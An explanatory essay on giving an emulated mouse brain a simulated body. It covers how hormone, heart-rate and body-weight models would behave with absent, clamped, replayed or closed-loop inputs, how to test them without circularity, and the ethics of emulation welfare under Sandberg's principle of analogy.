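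At rest, ACTH and corticosterone both settle at about 0.129, and the term 1 + p₂·o·r is 1.07. When CRH jumps to 10, ACTH adjusts within minutes, before the adrenal glands have responded, so it rises tenfold. Corticosterone then rises, and as more of it binds to receptors, the term grows to 1.64. Both hormones settle at about 0.849, 6.6 times their resting level. When CRH returns to 1, corticosterone is still high, so ACTH briefly falls below its resting level.

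| Stage | ACTH, loop closed | Corticosterone, loop closed | ACTH, corticosterone clamped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Soon after the stress begins | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Later in the stress | 6.6 | 6.6 | 10 |
| Soon after the stress ends | 0.66 | 6.6 | 1 |

The values are multiples of the resting level. If the programmer holds corticosterone at its resting level, nothing restrains the pituitary, and ACTH stays at ten times its resting level until the stress ends. An observer who compared this reading with those of living mice would overestimate the severity of the episode by about 50 percent.

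Walker, Terry and Lightman's model includes corticosterone's restraint of the pituitary but leaves out its effect on the hypothalamus. In an emulation, the CRH neurons should produce that effect themselves, provided the brain model includes their hormone receptors and the slow changes in how much CRH they make. *Perturbing the Hypothalamic–Pituitary–Adrenal Axis* (Kim, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2018) adds an equation in which cortisol, the human equivalent of corticosterone, gradually reduces the store of CRH ready for release. A programmer who connected this second model to such an emulation would have to delete that equation, or the feedback would act twice.

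### Doubts about the hormone models

It is uncertain how long the adrenal glands take to respond to ACTH. *Onset, timing, and exposure therapy of stress disorders* (Kim et al., 2016) cites experiments in which rats' glands took three to six minutes, but Walker, Terry and Lightman mostly illustrated their model with delays of about 10 to 15 minutes. In the infusion experiment, ACTH had clearly risen after 10 minutes and corticosterone after 20.

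The delay may not cause the pulses. Churilov and Milton (2022), in *Modeling pulsativity in the hypothalamic–pituitary–adrenal hormonal axis*, propose that cells in the pituitary build up an electrical charge and release ACTH each time the charge reaches a threshold. Their model pulses without any delay, and it can explain why an isolated human pituitary still releases ACTH in pulses. The two models behave similarly in a healthy animal, but if corticosterone is absent or held constant, ACTH should stop pulsing in the 2010 model and could continue pulsing in the newer one. The choice of model would therefore matter for an emulation whose partial body leaves corticosterone absent or constant.

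One experiment contradicts the simple adrenal equation, in which constant ACTH produces constant corticosterone. *Glucocorticoid-Mediated Developmental Programming of Vertebrate Stress Responsivity* describes rats given a drug that suppressed their own ACTH. Pulses of ACTH made their adrenal glands release corticosterone, but a constant infusion did not.

Models of this kind have also fitted human data poorly. Kim, D'Orsogna and Chou describe a test of five of them, in which each model predicted cortisol from the measured ACTH of 17 healthy people. Even the best model's predictions differed from the measured cortisol by a factor of about ten. Adjusting the models to better follow the daily rhythm reduced the average error only from 94 to 66 percent.

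Long runs would need further equations for slow changes in the glands. *A new model for the HPA axis explains dysregulation of stress hormones* includes equations that let the hormone-producing tissue of the pituitary and adrenal glands grow or shrink over weeks, depending on how strongly hormones stimulate it. Without them, lasting stress would not change the amount of this tissue in an emulated mouse.

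### A heart that answers the medulla

Models of heart rate have to represent the pressure sensors, the brain's response and the heart. *Evaluating the Hemodynamical Response of a Cardiovascular System*, which simulates patients with a mechanical heart pump, describes baroreceptor firing with an S-shaped curve:

f = (f_min + f_max·e^((P − Pₙ)/k)) / (1 + e^((P − Pₙ)/k))

P depends on both the blood pressure and how fast it is changing. At the pressure Pₙ, the firing rate f is halfway between its minimum and maximum, and k determines how gradually f changes around that point.

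The model then converts sympathetic firing, f_s, into a change in the interval between heartbeats, ΔT_s:

τ_s·dΔT_s/dt = −ΔT_s + G_s·ln(f_s(t − D_s) − f_s,min + 1)

The gain G_s is negative, so more firing shortens the interval. D_s is the delay before the heart begins to respond, and τ_s determines how gradually it responds. Vagal firing lengthens the interval and acts faster. Adding both changes to the heart's intrinsic interval gives the time to the next beat.

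Between these two equations, the published model has formulas that turn baroreceptor firing into sympathetic and vagal firing. In an emulation, the simulated medulla would do this conversion instead. *Sensitivity analysis of closed-loop one-chamber and four-chamber models with baroreflex* explains that models of this kind already express nerve activity in spikes per second, which makes the connection fairly natural.

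Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mouse heart has an intrinsic interval of 115 milliseconds between beats. At rest, the sympathetic nerves subtract 10 and the vagus adds 15, giving 120 milliseconds, or 500 beats per minute. An injury changes these contributions to −20 and +5, so the interval falls to 100 milliseconds and the rate rises to 600. The faster heart raises blood pressure, the baroreceptors fire more, and the medulla adjusts the contributions to −16 and +9. The rate settles at 556. If the programmer clamps the baroreceptor signal but still lets the outflow drive a model heart, the rate stays at 600, so the clamp exaggerates the marker, as it does with ACTH.

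Clamping could also distort heart rate variability. According to *Baroreflex contribution to blood pressure and heart rate oscillations*, the first detailed models of the circulation could not reproduce its spontaneous variation. A later model produced the ten-second rhythm seen in human blood pressure by adding a delay to the baroreceptor loop. Clamping the baroreceptor signal removes that source of variation, so a calm emulation might have the low variability that would suggest pain in a living mouse.

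### From missed meals to lost weight

Guo and Hall (2009), in *Estimating the Continuous-Time Dynamics of Energy and Fat Metabolism in Mice*, used the conservation of energy to work out how much energy mice spent from their weight and food intake. Guo and Hall (2011), in *Predicting Changes of Body Weight, Body Fat, Energy Expenditure*, then reversed the calculation to predict weight from food intake. The central equation is

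9.4·dFM/dt + 1.8·dFFM/dt = EI − EE

FM is fat mass and FFM is the mass of everything else, both in grams. EI is the energy eaten each day and EE the energy spent, in kilocalories. A gram of fat stores far more energy than a gram of other tissue. A second function determines how much other tissue a mouse gains or loses with each gram of fat, which is only about 0.1 grams in a lean animal. Apart from a small cost for building tissue, energy spent is

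EE = 2.1 + 0.4·ΔEI + 0.15·FFM + 0.03·FM + λ·BW

The first term covers keeping warm at 22 °C, and ΔEI is the change from normal food intake. BW is body weight, and λ represents physical activity and is normally 0.22.

A 25-gram mouse with 3 grams of fat burns 2.1 + 3.3 + 0.09 + 5.5, or about 11 kilocalories a day, and eats the same amount to keep its weight steady. If an injury makes it eat 30 percent less, its intake falls to 7.7 kilocalories a day and the energy it burns falls to 9.7, leaving a shortfall of 2. The mouse then loses about 0.22 grams a day, just under 1 percent of its weight.

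Even a mouse that ate nothing for a day would lose only about 3 percent of its body weight in this model, but Talbot's mice lost nearly 11 percent on the day of transmitter surgery. Losses of water, stored carbohydrate and gut contents probably account for much of the difference, and Guo and Hall caution that their 2009 method does not work within a single day. To match weight loss after surgery, a simulated body would also have to include drinking and water loss.

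Reduced movement can reverse the result. If the injured mouse also moved half as much, it would save 2.75 kilocalories a day, more than the shortfall, and would slowly gain weight. An observer would then find its weight reassuring, even though the mouse was eating poorly and moving much less.

Simulated weight follows from eating, activity and temperature, so it adds little evidence for someone who already has those records. *Input estimation for drug discovery using optimal control* examines whether researchers could estimate mice's food intake from their weight alone. Simulated weight might be mainly useful for letting a laboratory apply its existing humane endpoints.

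Guo and Hall set the energy model's parameters using 47 healthy mice on different diets, then used the same parameters to predict the weight and fat of 30 other healthy mice. Most predictions fell within one standard error of the measurements. The team had failed to check energy use directly in the earlier study, partly because of faulty equipment and partly because some mice lost weight when moved to the measuring cages.

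The model cannot make an emulation hungry because it doesn't simulate ghrelin or the changes in blood glucose from meal to meal. It does calculate fat mass, from which a programmer could estimate leptin.

### What each kind of input would do

Researchers have come close to clamping and replaying corticosterone in living rats by removing the adrenal glands and infusing the hormone either at a constant rate or in pulses. *Corticosterone pattern-dependent glucocorticoid receptor binding and transcriptional regulation within the liver* describes pulses based on the pattern in intact rats. Each infusion lasted 20 minutes in every hour, which made the level swing between about 64 and 374 nanograms per millilitre.

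Walker, Spiga and colleagues cite experiments in which replacing hormone pulses with a constant level caused abnormal gene activity and weakened the animals' physiological and behavioural responses to stress. A clamped emulation might therefore react less to a threat, even though the missing feedback would tend to prolong its hormonal response.

Artificial hormone pulses can restore the normal rhythm, but they don't respond to events. *Dynamics of ACTH and Cortisol Secretion and Implications for Disease* describes rats without adrenal glands that heard a noise during either the rise or the fall of an infused pulse. ACTH increased more during the rise. The timing also changed activity in the amygdala and hippocampus and how the rats coped with the noise. If an emulation received hormone levels replayed from a recording, its reaction to an injury would therefore depend partly on where the recording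 was at the time. Setting the daily rhythm several hours off could also matter. *Phase-shifting the circadian glucocorticoid profile induces disordered feeding behaviour* links a mistimed daily rhythm of the hormone to disturbed eating, which an observer might mistake for a sign of pain.

| Input to the brain | Markers it restores | Possible effect on the emulated animal |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | None | The medulla may respond as if blood pressure had collapsed; CRH neurons may become overactive |
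| Clamped | None | Close to normal at rest, but with weaker reactions to stress and slower recovery |
| Replayed | None; the recording reflects another mouse | Natural rhythms, but reactions that depend on accidental timing |
| Closed-loop | Heart rate, its variability, stress hormones and weight, as far as the organ models are accurate | Normal restraints on the stress response, along with any hunger or sickness the body model includes; errors can build up around the loop |

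Simulated organs could be connected one way, so that they display a heart rate or ACTH level but send nothing back to the brain. This would restore a reading even if the brain's bodily input were absent, held constant or replayed, but the reading would reflect the output of a brain with abnormal feedback.

### When the marker repeats the modeller's assumption

A simulated heart is useful as a marker only if the emulated brain controls it through realistic connections. Suppose a modeller decides that activity in one group of neurons, S, represents pain, and sets

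heart rate = 500 + 100·S

The heart will then race whenever S rises, including during hunger or play if S also rises then. If pain occurs without a rise in S, the heart will not respond to it. A perfect match between heart rate and S would not be evidence that either one tracks pain.

Published models use equations of this form for good reasons. *A Model of the Cardiorespiratory Response to Aerobic Exercise* raises the target blood pressure in proportion to workload, so that the simulated heart behaves like that of someone exercising. Researchers can set and measure workload. If a programmer replaced it with a "pain level", the equation would look much the same but would depend on the quantity that researchers are trying to infer from the marker.

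The assumption can also be harder to notice. *Regulation of ultradian pulsatility and stress responses in the human hypothalamic–pituitary–adrenal axis* fits a model to data from ten healthy, unstressed people, then compares it with three patterns of cortisol seen in heart surgery patients. The model reproduced all three, but the researchers chose a different shape of CRH signal for each. Nobody had measured the patients' CRH, so the result shows that the model can produce these patterns, but not that it can predict which one a patient will have.

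In an emulation, the brain would supply the CRH signal, which would remove much of the programmer's freedom to choose it. But the programmer would still have to decide how much CRH each burst of firing releases. If the programmer adjusts that figure until an injured emulation has the expected corticosterone level, the level is no longer independent evidence.

### Tests that avoid the circle

Modellers could set the organs' parameters using only data recorded in the absence of pain. For the adrenal axis, they could use responses to infusions of CRH and ACTH. For the heart, they could use recordings from anaesthetised mice whose sympathetic and vagal nerves are stimulated, or from mice running on a wheel. For weight, they could use Guo and Hall's feeding data. They would then fix every parameter before simulating an operation.

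Each simulated organ should pass a test on its own before researchers connect it to the emulated brain. They could record nerve activity in living mice, feed it to the model heart and see whether it beats at the right rate. The comparison of five hormone models used the same approach, with measured ACTH as the input. If a model fails this test, the whole emulation might later succeed only because errors in the brain and the body cancel out.

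The main test would be to predict recovery from surgery in mice whose data the modellers had not seen. Specific targets could include the second rise in heart rate that Arras and colleagues found in untreated mice and the faster recovery they found with carprofen. Because carprofen acts mainly outside the brain, the emulation would need either a model of the inflamed wound or nerve signals recorded from treated and untreated mice.

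Matching only the first day's rise would be weak evidence, since a formula that made every marker jump after surgery and then fade could do the same. Two checks would help to rule this out:

- The team could drive the organs with outflow from an uninjured copy of the brain while leaving the simulated wound in place. If the heart still raced, the effect would come from the body model.
- The team could also simulate running, mating and fear. A realistic heart should speed up during the first two and sometimes slow down during the third. One that responded only to injury would probably have the modeller's idea of pain built into it.

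Success would be good evidence that the emulated brain sends normal commands to its organs, but it would not prove that the emulation felt pain, because patients under general anaesthesia can have similar responses.

### The case for and against a fuller body

A closed-loop body could make distress easier to notice. Veterinary staff know how to respond to a mouse that has lost a fifth of its weight, but few people could interpret the firing of its medulla. A fuller body could also restore natural limits on distress. Corticosterone helps end the stress response and restrains inflammation, a slowing heart may dampen fear in a mouse that has frozen in fear, and hunger can suppress lasting pain.

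The simulated body could also add suffering. An emulation with immune signals could have fever, nausea and the soreness of an inflamed wound, and one with a simulated stomach and energy stores can starve. A faulty body model might be worse than an accurate one or none at all, for example if cytokines rose without the brain's usual control.

Better detection helps only if someone acts on it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an injured brain-only emulation suffers 10 units of distress an hour and nobody notices for ten hours, for a total of 100. A fuller simulated body raises the distress to 14 units an hour but lets staff notice and stop the run after three hours, for a total of 42. If the laboratory has no rule for stopping and the run lasts all ten hours, the total is 140. If the emulation is never injured, the fuller body has no such benefit but may still add hunger.

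A laboratory could simulate only part of the body. For example, it could close the feedback loops for blood pressure and corticosterone, keep the animal's energy signals at the level of a mouse with free access to food, and leave out inflammation. This would keep some of the natural restraints and avoid much of the added misery, but it would lose the relief from lasting pain that hunger brings. Some experiments, such as a test of an arthritis drug, would still need an inflamed joint, and the laboratory would then have to justify the pain much as it would for living mice.

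### Sandberg's rule and its critics

In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Sandberg proposed a principle of analogy for deciding how to treat virtual animals. According to Gizmodo, the principle is to assume that an emulated system could have the same mental processes as the original. Sandberg wrote in the paper (quoted in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*) that if it is cruel to pinch a living mouse's tail, it is also cruel to pinch the tail of its emulation. Sandberg doubted that people would ever agree on whether software can suffer, and recommended a "better safe than sorry" approach.

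For the simulated operation, the rule clearly advises providing pain relief and stopping if the animal deteriorates. It is harder to apply to missing organs, because even an exact copy of the brain could receive inputs that the original never had. A better comparison might be a living mouse that had lost the same organs. Researchers who remove a rat's adrenal glands usually give it salt water, and often hormones, to replace what it has lost. By analogy, researchers emulating a brain should supply the missing signals or have evidence that the animal does better without them.

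Some critics would object that the rule protects things that may feel nothing. In *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson discusses a philosophical paper on emulation and agrees that nobody knows much about which things are conscious. Anyone who accepts biological naturalism would expect the precautions to be wasted. The usual reply is that a wasted painkiller costs little, while ignoring real pain could be a serious wrong. That reply is weaker if the precautions are expensive. If they made emulations as slow and costly as living mice, laboratories might keep using the animals, whose capacity for pain is in much less doubt.

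The rule of assuming that an emulation feels what the original mouse felt may also protect the emulation too little. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, in a passage that Gizmodo quotes, warned that the first conscious machines could have all kinds of deficits and suffer from them. The original may have been calm when researchers scanned it, while the emulation wakes without any heartbeat signals. A cautious laboratory would therefore also watch for states the original never had, by starting with short runs and checking the emulated brain's activity before any experiment.

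Sandberg's rule does not settle who should make these decisions. *Sims and Vulnerability* argues that the vulnerability of conscious emulations is more a matter of institutional design than of individual ethics. For a mouse emulation, an ethics committee could review the blood pressure, hormone and hunger settings along with the planned procedure, instead of leaving those settings to the programmer who connects the body.
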